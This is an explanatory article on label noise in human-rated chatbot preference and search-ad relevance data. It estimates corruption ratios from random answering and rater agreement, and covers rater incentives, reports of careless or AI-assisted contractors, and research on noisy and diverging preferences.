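# Careless and random labels from human raters in preference and relevance data

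## What do raters label, and when is a label corrupted?

Many machine-learning systems learn from judgements that people make for pay. A company hires workers, called raters, annotators or labellers, to judge items one at a time, and records each verdict as a label. It then trains a model to give similar verdicts on items that no person has seen. Chatbots learn in this way which of two responses people prefer, and search engines learn whether a result or an advertisement fits a user's query. Standard training treats every label as equally reliable, whether the rater thought for two minutes or clicked without reading. Label noise is the general term for labels that differ from those a careful, informed judge would give.

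### Two labelling tasks

A rater who compares chatbot responses reads a conversation and two candidate replies, then picks the better one. That choice is a preference label. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people react to advertising inside chatbot responses, uses this format. It randomised the order of the two replies and included an attention-check question with a verifiable answer, to filter out labels from people who failed it.

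*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to reschedule something for 10 AM. One response keeps to that time and the other moves it to 2 PM. This pair is easy, and nearly any attentive rater will choose the first response. In another of the paper's examples, both responses are appropriate, but one offers practical help while the other focuses on empathy and reassurance, so sensible raters may well disagree.

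In the advertising task, the rater sees a search query next to an ad and grades how well they match. *AdNanny* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Microsoft's Bing Ads in which the query is "cheap hotel in downtown Paris" and the ad offers a luxury five-star hotel in central Paris. The ad matches the location but not the price, so its label is Fair, on a scale of bad, fair and good. A relevance label can also be a plain yes or no, or a grade on a longer scale. In *Scalable Semantic Matching of Queries to Ads in Sponsored Search Advertising* (2016), editors graded more than 24,000 query-ad pairs on five levels, from Bad to Perfect. The Deep Learning track of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems, uses four levels for ordinary search results. These run from 0 for an irrelevant passage to 3 for one that is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer (*Can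 Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, 2026).

### From label to training data

Developers use preference labels to train a reward model, a model that gives each response a numerical score. Each label becomes a record of a prompt, the response that the rater preferred and the response that the rater rejected. The reward model reads the prompt with each response in turn and produces two scores, r(A) and r(B). To connect the scores with the rater's choice, developers commonly use a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

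P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The probability that a rater prefers A depends only on A's score minus B's, which the function σ converts to a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible, which widens the reward margin, the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If the rater picked the wrong response, the same adjustment raises the worse response's score relative to the better one's.

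Developers then tune the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Pan and colleagues point out that the reward model is the only channel through which preferences reach the chatbot at this stage, so its mistakes pass straight on. (Their own method works with verdicts on single responses, such as likes, which are easier to collect from users of a product than comparisons are.)

A relevance classifier learns from its labels more directly. *AutoRelAnnotator* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes one for product ads at Walmart, where three trained annotators produce about 3,000 labels a day at 50 cents each, using five grades from Embarrassing to Excellent. The classifier takes a query and a product title and computes a score for each grade, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm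 of the probability the classifier gave the recorded grade. Suppose it gives 70% to Excellent and 1% to Embarrassing. The loss is about 0.4 if the label is Excellent, but 4.6 if a careless annotator clicked Embarrassing. In the second case, training pulls the classifier towards the careless answer.

Such classifiers determine what users see. *Approximating Categorical Similarity in Sponsored Search Relevance* (2018) describes a search engine whose relevance model filters out unsuitable ads after the engine has found candidates for a query.

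### Random share and corruption ratio

Whether a label is wrong depends on what it is compared with. Researchers compare it with a clean label, which they take as correct, usually because it comes from an expert or from the person who made the query. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) uses the second kind, from people who tagged the results of their own searches on Microsoft's Bing as good, neutral or bad. If researchers have only labels from outside judges, they can see that two judges disagree but not which one is wrong.

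The random share, s, is the share of labels that raters give without judging the item, as if by tossing a coin or rolling a die. The corruption ratio, ε, is the share of labels that are wrong. It is smaller than s because a random answer is sometimes right.

The link between them takes one step. Let there be K possible answers, and let a rater who does not look at the item pick each of them equally often. The rater then hits the clean label with probability 1/K, whichever answer that happens to be, and misses it with probability (K − 1)/K. If such labels make up a share s of the dataset and all the others are right, then

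ε = s(K − 1)/K

On a choice between two responses, 40% random answers therefore give 0.4 × 1/2 = 20% wrong labels. On a four-grade relevance scale the same 40% gives 0.4 × 3/4 = 30%. Longer scales leave less room for luck:

| Possible answers (K) | Example | Wrong labels if 40% are random | Wrong labels if all are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two chatbot responses | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | Bing Ads (bad, fair, good) | 27% | 67% |
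| 4 | TREC passages | 30% | 75% |
| 5 | Walmart ads | 32% | 80% |

The formula gives a lower limit for real data, since raters who judge the item also make mistakes. If they err at a rate e, the corruption ratio becomes s(K − 1)/K + (1 − s)e. For example, if 40% of the answers to a two-way choice are random and the raters who judge the item err 10% of the time, 26% of the labels are wrong.

The share of random answers that are wrong also changes when engineers merge grades. *LORE* (2025), a model for search relevance, uses four levels but treats the lower two as irrelevant and the upper two as relevant. A grade picked uniformly at random is wrong three times in four, but only half the time after merging, so a dataset with 40% random answers has 30% wrong grades and 20% wrong yes-or-no labels.

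Researchers use "corruption ratio" and "noise rate" for two different quantities, so anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which one each paper reports. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) defines the corruption rate as the proportion of labels that are wrong. In *A Non-Intrusive Correction Algorithm for Classification Problems with Corrupted Data* (2020), the corruption ratio is the share of labels that the experimenters replace with a random draw, which can match the original label. One of its two-class examples has a ratio of 0.9 and draws the new labels with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. If the two classes are equally common, only 45% of the labels end up wrong.

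Part of the confusion comes from how experimenters add uniform noise to a clean dataset. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) finds that earlier work defines this noise in two ways, drawing the random label either from all possible labels or only from the wrong ones. On a four-answer task, a stated noise rate of 40% means 30% wrong labels under the first definition and 40% under the second.

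### Kinds of noise and kinds of rater

Two datasets with the same corruption ratio can differ in where the errors fall. Under uniform noise, an error is equally likely on every item. A rater who tosses a coin produces uniform noise, because they pick the response with the 2 PM mistake in the rescheduling example half the time, as often as they pick either response in a near tie.

Class-dependent noise varies with the correct answer. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), gives the example of a dog, which people mistake for a cat more often than for a fish. Lazy raters can produce this kind of noise too. In past TREC judging pools, 64% of passages had grade 0 and 6% had grade 3. A fixed-answer rater, who gives the same answer whatever the item, would be wrong on 36% of such a pool by always choosing 0, and on 94% by always choosing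 3. A die-roller, who picks one of the four grades at random, would be wrong on 75%. Always choosing 0 can thus produce fewer wrong labels overall than choosing at random, though it gets every relevant passage wrong.

Item-dependent noise varies from item to item and is higher for close calls. In Pan and colleagues' example, the choice between the practical and the empathetic response will get many more contrary votes than the choice between the two appointment times. The Bradley-Terry formula already accounts for some of this, since it gives the lower-scoring response a 45% chance of winning when the score margin is 0.2 and a 5% chance when it is 3. But it has no term for a rater who ignores the margin altogether.

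Real labelling errors look more like item-dependent noise than like random flips. Agro and Aldarmaki (2023) write in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* that errors often correlate with features of the text or with the particular annotator. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, using small photographs each labelled by about fifty people. They simulated raters by training imperfect models, whose errors cluster on hard pictures, and compared them with uniform and class-dependent flipping. The simulated raters came closest to the human labels at every noise level, but the advantage was modest. At the lowest noise level, their distance from the human labels was 0.180, against 0.196 for class-dependent and 0.207 for uniform noise.

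The rater's reasons also matter. A careless rater labels items without judging them and does not care which labels they get. Someone who poisons a dataset chooses false labels on purpose. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) describes a hypothetical adversary who submits a second-best guess because people easily confuse it with the truth. Attentive raters can also honestly disagree about the same pair because they value different things, and a minority vote cast for that reason is not a mistake in the way that a random click is.

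Zhao, Rush and Goyal, in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, likewise separate apathetic from adversarial voters on public websites where visitors compare chatbots. Adversarial labels can be more useful than apathetic ones, because consistently wrong answers contain information about the correct ones. In the simulations of *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023), 90% of the raters were trolls. A statistical method based on consistency among raters recovered the correct labels with high accuracy when the trolls almost always gave the wrong answer, but failed when they answered at random.

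### Where would a ratio of 30% or 50% come from?

Researchers often test robustness to label noise at high corruption ratios. The survey by Song and colleagues illustrates the problem with a network trained under 40% uniform noise, and *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) includes reward models trained after 30% of the preference labels were deliberately swapped. Such tests are easy to run because the experimenter can corrupt a clean dataset by computer. How much they matter in practice depends on whether any real process produces so many errors.

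The human labels that Gu and colleagues used had an error rate of about 4.8%, while their simulated datasets had rates of 13.0%, 21.7% and 52.4%. To compare the two at equal noise levels, they had to duplicate wrong human labels. High error rates also require a large share of random answers. For 30% of two-way preference labels to be wrong through random answering alone, 60% of all answers must be random. For 50% to be wrong, every answer must be random, and the labels then contain no information about which response is better. Five-grade relevance labels reach a 50% error rate when 62.5% of answers are random.

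Human raters are still a plausible source of corrupted labels, because they label in bulk and can answer without reading. No attacker has to be involved. *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) gives crowdsourced labelling, in which many people do small tasks online for a company, as a natural setting for a model where the error rate varies between items but stays below a fixed limit under one half. According to *Noise in Classification* (2020), researchers who apply such models to crowdsourced data are in effect assuming that most labellers would get any given item right. Random answers to a two-way choice fit that assumption as long as the other raters are mostly correct. If 80% of answers were random and the rest were correct, the expected error rate would be 40%. Agreement rates between raters provide much of the evidence on how often raters actually answer at random.

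Papers on label noise often cite a range of 8.0% to 38.5% wrong labels in real datasets. *Leveraging Inter-rater Agreement for Classification in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (Bucarelli, Cassano and colleagues) repeats this range and credits the survey by Song and colleagues. In the survey's list of datasets, the lower figure is for ANIMAL-10N, a set of pictures of easily confused animals that people labelled by hand. The upper figure is for Clothing1M, a million pictures crawled from online shops, so it is poor evidence about paid raters. CIFAR-10N is a better match, because workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled its photographs in ten classes. Its error rate is about 9%, 18% or 40%, depending on which version of the human labels is used. All three datasets contain images, not chatbot responses or search advertisements.

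## Why would a paid rater answer carelessly or at random?

A rater who earns a fixed sum per item can often make more money by clicking without reading. How much more depends on how long an honest judgement takes and how often the employer refuses to pay for bad work. The gain is easy to estimate for the job described in *An Analysis of Assessor Behavior in Crowdsourced Preference Judgments* (Zhu and Carterette, 2010). Zhu and Carterette paid workers on Mechanical Turk 13 cents to compare 17 pairs of search-result pages, and told them the set would take five to seven minutes.

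### What a rater gains by not reading

A careful worker who takes six minutes a set spends about 21 seconds on each pair and earns $1.30 an hour. A worker who clicks without looking, at three seconds a pair, would finish a set in 51 seconds. If enough of this work were available, that worker could complete about 70 sets an hour and earn about $9.20, seven times as much.

Rejected work lowers that figure. Let w be the pay per item, t the seconds a careful worker needs for it, c the seconds a careless worker needs, and p the chance that the employer accepts a careless set. If the employer always accepts careful work, it brings in 3600w/t an hour. Careless work brings in 3600wp/c, so it pays better whenever

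p > c/t

In this example c/t is about 14%, so reading pays better only if the employer rejects at least 86% of careless sets.

Zhu and Carterette checked workers' answers with two traps among the 17 pairs. Each trap showed the same page twice, so the only sensible answer was "no preference". A worker who picks at random among left, right and no preference passes one trap a third of the time and both a ninth of the time. With both traps, the random worker's expected earnings fall to about $1.02 an hour, slightly below the honest wage. With a single trap they would be about $3.06, more than twice the honest wage. A worker who always clicked "no preference" would pass both traps and keep the full $9.20.

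The pay rate w does not appear in the condition, because a raise benefits careful and careless workers in the same proportion. Higher pay can still lead workers to give some extra attention. In *Logging the Search Self-Efficacy of Amazon Mechanical Turkers*, Feild, Jones and colleagues (2010) offered 100 workers 50 cents each for a questionnaire and another 100 workers 5 cents each. The better-paid group spent an average of 135 seconds on it, about a third longer than the other group's 99 seconds. High pay also attracts people who come only for the money. In *Increasing cheat robustness of crowdsourcing tasks*, Eickhoff and de Vries (2012) cite a 2008 image-labelling study in which raising the reward improved quality up to a point, after which it attracted more cheaters and quality fell.

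Many chatbot raters earn an hourly wage, so clicking faster does not raise their pay. But hourly pay gives employers a reason to set time limits, and a rater who cannot finish in time has to skim or guess.

### Deadlines at Google and spam at Scale AI

Alba (2023) reported in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* that people who rated answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot, could earn as little as $14 an hour at outside firms such as Appen and Accenture. Internal documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Six workers told Alba that they had been given more tasks, and more complex ones, over the previous year. They had to judge answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws without any particular expertise.

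Raters could follow the instructions and still approve a false answer. The instructions told them to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not require a rigorous fact check to judge helpfulness. But Google's rules have not always forced unqualified raters to guess. According to Android Authority, past instructions for rating Gemini, Bard's successor, told raters to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, for example in coding or mathematics.

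Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker, told Alba that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this. It also said that its suppliers, as the employers, set pay, hours and tasks, and that the ratings do not directly affect its models' output. But Google also said the ratings provide feedback for improving the models, so wrong ratings could still do harm indirectly.

Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a Guardian article based partly on interviews with ten of Google's raters. One of them, who worked for the contractor GlobalLogic, at first had 30 minutes for each task. After about six months, she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each. At 250 words a minute, reading two such responses takes four minutes, which leaves eleven for fact-checking and rating. That is enough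 time to form a considered opinion, but perhaps not to check a page of medical or legal claims.

GlobalLogic's raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which also reports Google's reply that the ratings do not directly affect its models. The Nation (2025) reported that there were about 1,400 raters and that those hired through staffing agencies earned around two-thirds of their colleagues' wages. These accounts show that raters worked under pressure and often resented it, but not how many stopped reading what they were rating.

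Reports about Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, describe something closer to fraud. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises a 2025 investigation by the magazine Inc., based on internal documents about Scale's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale was supposed to staff the programme, called Bulba Experts, with specialists. According to the documents, contributors flooded it with "spam" (gibberish, incorrect information and ChatGPT-generated reasoning).

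Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid because supervisors could not catch them all, and that some came back after a ban by disguising their location. A former manager recalled that the company once put 800 spammers into a single team. In the condition above, p was high and spammers lost little when they were rejected.

Scale's spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. If the safeguards worked, Google received a smaller share of bad work than contributors submitted. Much of the spam was written text, so it is only indirect evidence about preference labels.

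A company may not know who is rating its data. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters used false names to enter a black market for accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so people there let workers elsewhere use their accounts and split the earnings. One worker in Kenya said the Canadian owner of an account gave him half. Another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Some of these workers may be skilled and careful, but a ban deters people less if they can rent another account. Outlier replied that it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

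None of these reports gives a corruption ratio, or even a random share. To estimate either, experts would have to rejudge a random sample of the labeled items. The reporters relied instead on interviews and internal documents, and the companies responded with general statements about their safeguards.

### Random, fixed and hurried answers

Research on crowdsourcing provides counts, though for simpler tasks. Eickhoff and de Vries posted two jobs in 2010 and 2011 through CrowdFlower, a service that passed most of the work to Mechanical Turk. One paid workers 2 cents to say whether a web page was relevant to a query. The other paid 5 cents to judge whether a page suited children of various ages and to answer a short survey. At least five workers judged each item.

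The researchers classed a worker as a cheater on a set of ten judgements if they disagreed with the majority at least half the time or failed a simple question about whether a page was in a language other than English. In the relevance job, 37.3% were cheaters, against 2.2% in the less familiar job about children. After the researchers added gold questions, the rates fell to 28.4% and 1.6%.

The way tasks were grouped also affected cheating. With gold questions in place, 28.4% of workers cheated when each set paired one page with ten different queries, 21.9% when it paired one query with ten different pages, and 18.5% when all ten pairs were unrelated. Large batches of work also attracted more cheaters than small ones. Both results fit the incentive, because a way of cheating saves more time when the worker can reuse it on many similar items.

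The test could miss some careless workers and catch some honest ones who happened to disagree with a careless majority, so the 37.3% figure does not measure how common random answering was. A worker who tosses a coin on ten yes-or-no items has about a 38% chance of agreeing with the majority at least six times, and the language question had to catch those who did. If all the cheaters' answers were coin tosses and every other label was right, the corruption ratio would be about 19%, but cheaters also use other methods.

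One way to answer without doing the task is to give the same answer every time, which Eickhoff and de Vries also describe in their earlier workshop paper, *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?*. In the job described in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010), a worker could score 82% by always answering "Not Matching". The actual workers averaged between 69% and 79% across five experiments, so a rater who always gave that answer would have looked better than the typical honest one.

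Zhu and Carterette looked for careless behaviour in preference judgements, which are closer to the work of chatbot raters. Their workers chose between two page layouts and rated the pictures on the pages as poor, OK or good. Eight people failed the traps and lost their pay. Of the 25 who passed, 17 started slowly and sped up as they learned the task, as one would expect. Six alternated between quick and slow answers, which the researchers took as a possible sign of wandering attention, and two were interrupted.

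A few more workers were careless in rating the pictures. Two of the 25 gave all or nearly all the pictures the same rating. Another two alternated between ratings in a regular cycle, apparently to make their answers look varied. Zhu and Carterette estimated the probability of such a cycle arising by chance at less than one in a thousand. Some of these workers seemed to take the layout comparison seriously and neglect only the pictures, so the same person can be reliable on one question and careless on the next. The pilot had only 33 workers, too few to estimate how common carelessness is among raters in general. It does suggest that people who want to look random are bad at it, and other research has found that real spammers answer less randomly than ordinary raters.

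Hurried raters are harder to count because they read part of the item. Someone who skims two chatbot responses will still notice that one moved an appointment to the wrong time, but may miss a false statement in the fourth paragraph. Hurried raters therefore make more errors on the items that need the most attention, so their errors are item-dependent noise.

### Raters who let a chatbot answer

Now that chatbots are widely available, a rater can also hand the whole task to one. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of OpenAI contractors work on conversations from real ChatGPT users. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses, all of which a chatbot can do in seconds.

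Some contractors have been fired for using AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One saw colleagues using AI "all the time" and said that "tons" of people, out of thousands, had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

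Dismissals don't show what share of raters use chatbots, because they count only the people whom reviewers caught, and the reviewers had little evidence. Their instructions forbade AI-detection software as unreliable, so they looked for repetitive wording, suspicious punctuation and very quick work. The first two signs appear only in written comments, so a rater who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better and clicks on its choice leaves neither.

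A chatbot gets many easy items right, so labels copied from it may be better than a careless rater's own. But unlike raters who answer at random, raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement makes the labels look more reliable than they are.

Cox also quotes a fourth contractor, who has trained models for various AI companies and said they either deliberately pick the worst response or "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly." If such a person chose randomly between two responses half the time and correctly picked out the worse one the other half, three in four of their labels would be wrong. This is one anonymous person's account, and it mixes carelessness with sabotage, but it is direct testimony that random answering occurs in this kind of work.

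### Attentive raters also give unstable answers

Even raters who read both responses may not hold their preferences firmly. Wenbin Wu tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly replaces what a person has chosen and sees whether the person objects. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the replacements at the time.

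Wu recruited 50 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each read 20 short exchanges from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences and chose the better of two responses. On some trials, a second page then showed the chosen response, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked for a written reason. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected response instead. The page showed only one response, so participants had to remember which one they had picked.

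The participants failed to report the swap on 91% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of their swaps. One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The second page showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, yet the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

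The 91% figure measures how often people overlook a substituted response. It is not the share of preference labels that are wrong, because the participants made their choices before the swap, and in ordinary labelling nobody replaces a response afterwards. If a software fault recorded 1% of choices the wrong way round and the raters then reviewed them on a page like Wu's, they would miss about 91% of those errors, leaving 0.91% of all labels wrong.

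The written reasons also show that many participants had not forgotten their choice. In about 35% of the swapped trials, the reason matched the response the person had originally picked, even though the other one was on the screen. In 21%, it matched the one on the screen, as in the Lucifer case. Another 36% of the reasons were too vague to match either, for example "Good response. I like it". Asking raters to explain their choices is therefore a weak check on whether a company has recorded those choices correctly.

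Wu did not ask participants to judge the same pair twice, so the experiment does not show how often they would have changed their minds. Professional raters, who often see both responses throughout, might also notice more swaps. The participants' agreement with the dataset's existing labels is more directly relevant to label noise. Their choices before any swap matched those labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when coin tosses would match on 50%. When Anthropic built the dataset, researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time. Low agreement can come from careless answers, honest differences of taste, or pairs in which neither response is clearly better, and the agreement rate alone does not show how much each contributes.

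## How much of the preference data on chatbot responses is wrong?

Researchers seldom have clean labels for preference data, so they judge its quality by how often raters agree. To estimate the share of wrong labels from agreement, they have to make assumptions about how often each rater errs and whether one response in each pair is really better. Depending on those assumptions, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers can mean that 37% of the workers' labels are wrong, or 25%, or almost none.

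### Who agreed with whom

The best-known agreement rates date from 2020 to 2023 and concern models much weaker than today's. The earliest comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study of summaries. Anthropic later followed the study's training approach for its own chatbot. Stiennon and colleagues paid labellers by the hour, showed them how the researchers had judged some practice comparisons, and fired the weakest labellers. In the training data, two labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time. On a set of comparisons that the researchers also judged, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points).

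*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported similar rates of agreement for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and chose them with a screening test. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time.

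Anthropic took a looser approach for its public preference dataset, HH-RLHF. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) selected crowd workers for their writing, expecting that people who write well and hold interesting conversations would also judge responses well. They did not screen workers by how often their choices matched anyone else's. They later compared workers' choices with researchers' on roughly 320 comparisons and found about 63% agreement, which they called poor next to the rates for InstructGPT and the summaries. They suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. But the dataset also leaves out comparisons on which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so some of the closest calls were already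 missing.

*Aligning to Illusions* reports 56.1% agreement between two groups of online workers on the same dataset, but this does not show which group was right more often.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) misreads an earlier study when it states that 19–37% of the preferences crowd workers provide are noisy. It cites *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which measured how often raters agreed, not how many of their preferences were noisy. In that study, 58 people compared the answers of six chatbots to 80 questions. Most were graduate students, whom the researchers considered more skilled than crowd workers. When two people both picked a winner, they agreed 81% of the time and disagreed 19% of the time. With ties counted as a third answer, they agreed 63%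 of the time and disagreed 37% of the time, whereas random voting would give 33% agreement.

Subtracting these two rates from 100% gives disagreement rates between peers of 19% and 37%. The larger one includes pairs on which one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Zheng and colleagues also collected votes from the general public on the website Chatbot Arena, but compared those votes only with AI judges' verdicts.

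Agreement also depends on which pairs the raters see. In the same study, people and GPT-4 agreed about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. Bai and colleagues expected good responses to be harder to tell apart than bad ones. Agreement rates from 2022 may therefore be too high to apply to comparisons between two strong current models.

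### From agreement to error

Suppose that one response in each pair is truly better, and that two raters each pick the wrong one with probability ε, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

a = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Solving for ε gives

ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

With a = 0.63, ε is about 0.25, meaning about a quarter of the labels are wrong. If random answers caused all the errors, the random share would be twice as large, or 49%. If instead the researcher is always right, every disagreement is the worker's mistake, so the corruption ratio is 37% and the random share is 74%.

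| Raters compared | Agreement | Wrong labels if both err equally | Wrong labels if only one of the two errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: two labellers | 72% | 17% | 28% |
| Summaries: labeller and researcher | 77% | 13% | 23% |
| InstructGPT: two training labellers | 72.6% | 16% | 27% |
| InstructGPT: two other labellers | 77.3% | 13% | 23% |
| HH-RLHF: worker and researcher | 63% | 25% | 37% |
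| HH-RLHF: original rater and Wu's participant | 56.1% | 33% | 44% |
| MT-Bench, without ties: two graduate-level judges | 81% | 11% | 19% |

The table leaves out the 63% agreement rate that includes ties, because the formula covers only two possible answers. If random voters choose evenly among three answers and the other voters are always right, 63% agreement implies a random share of 33% and a corruption ratio of 22%. The 37% that Gao and colleagues cite would be correct only if one judge in each pair never erred.

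For the summaries, researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons, so they cannot all have been right. If researchers err at a rate δ and labellers at a rate ε, then

ε = (1 − δ − a) / (1 − 2δ)

The researchers' agreement with each other implies that their own error rate, δ, is about 16%. Given that rate, their 77% agreement with the labellers implies that the labellers err on only about 10% of pairs. The margins of error are wide enough that the labellers could in fact be the less accurate group, but nothing in the data justifies treating the researchers' choices as clean labels. For Anthropic's data, the workers' estimated error rate is 37% if the researchers make no errors, 34% if they err on 10% of pairs, and 28% if they err on 20%.

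With 320 comparisons, sampling error could also move the agreement rate by about five points in either direction. The equal-error estimate would be 20% at 68% agreement and 30% at 58% agreement.

The equal-error estimate also assumes that raters are equally likely to err on every pair. Real errors cluster on close calls, and two raters who struggle with the same pairs will more often agree by making the same mistake. In the extreme case, raters get every easy pair right and guess on every hard one. To reach 63% agreement, they would have to guess on 74% of pairs, and 37% of their labels would be wrong. If the raters are equally good, err independently on each pair and never do worse than guessing, the corruption ratio is between 25% and 37%.

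The error rate can be higher if some responses mislead most people. Bai and colleagues noticed that workers often preferred responses with broken web links, though checking a link takes seconds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that the assertiveness of a response skews how many factual errors people see in it. Suppose such a feature leads both raters to choose the worse response on 10% of pairs, and errors on the other pairs are uniform. The same 63% agreement then means 36% of labels are wrong instead of 25%, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

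The summary data allow a rough check on whether raters err independently. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If researchers err on 16% of comparisons and labellers make independent mistakes, agreement should rise to 78%. If all the disagreement had come from labellers guessing on hard pairs, agreement would have stayed at 72%, because the majority of three guesses is still a guess. Much of the disagreement therefore came from choices that two other labellers would outvote. These could be individual mistakes or tastes that few labellers share.

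### A second opinion on Anthropic's labels

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked the labels in HH-RLHF against eight high-scoring public reward models. For each pair, they counted how many of the models gave the higher score to the response that the original rater had chosen. None did on 7.1% of pairs, and only one, two or three did on another 18.7%, so 25.8% of the labels went against most of the models. The share was 39% in the harmlessness data and 21% in the helpfulness data.

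These percentages don't measure how many labels are wrong, because reward models make mistakes too and may share some of them. Yeh and colleagues therefore drew 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement and asked three people to judge all 160 again, giving reasons. The three could also answer that both responses were good or that both were bad. Of the labels that no model supported and most of the three people also rejected, the researchers classed 64% as plain mistakes by the original rater. In one case, the user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities, but the rater preferred a reply that suggested board games again to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

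The counts also allow a rough estimate of how many raters answered at random. Attentive raters should get almost every easy pair right, so errors on those pairs come mostly from random answers. A random answer is wrong half the time, so doubling the error rate gives the share of random answers. The eight models all agreed on 44.2% of pairs, which are presumably the easier ones. The human label contradicted all eight on 16% of these pairs, or 7.1% of the whole dataset. If the models were always right, the share of random answers would be about 32%. If only 64% of the contradictions were plain mistakes, it would be closer to 20%.

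Both numbers are well below the 49% and 74% that follow from the agreement rate. They depend on a small sample and on models that may all be wrong in the same way, such as about what counts as harmless. But a later experiment also suggests that the labels the models most clearly disagreed with were often the wrong way round. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) cleaned the same dataset with six reward models and trained a chatbot on the result. When all six models disagreed with a label, reversing it produced a higher-scoring chatbot than deleting the pair. Deletion worked better when the researchers acted on every label that a majority of the models disagreed with.

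### Disagreement without error

If 20–32% of the workers' answers were random and everything else was clear-cut, workers and researchers should have agreed on 84–90% of pairs, but they agreed on 63%. A possible explanation for the gap is that many pairs have no single right answer, which is also the main objection to treating disagreement as error.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response in 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the difference in scores. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. By this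 measure, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then coded another 50 pairs from each. A disagreement could have several causes. Differences in length contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies were 356 and 53 words long. Unclear prompts contributed to 20% and 22% of disagreements, respectively. When a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one response described the virtues of the database and the other displayed a command prompt. Over 75% of disagreements involved factors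 such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and the researchers concluded that most came from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

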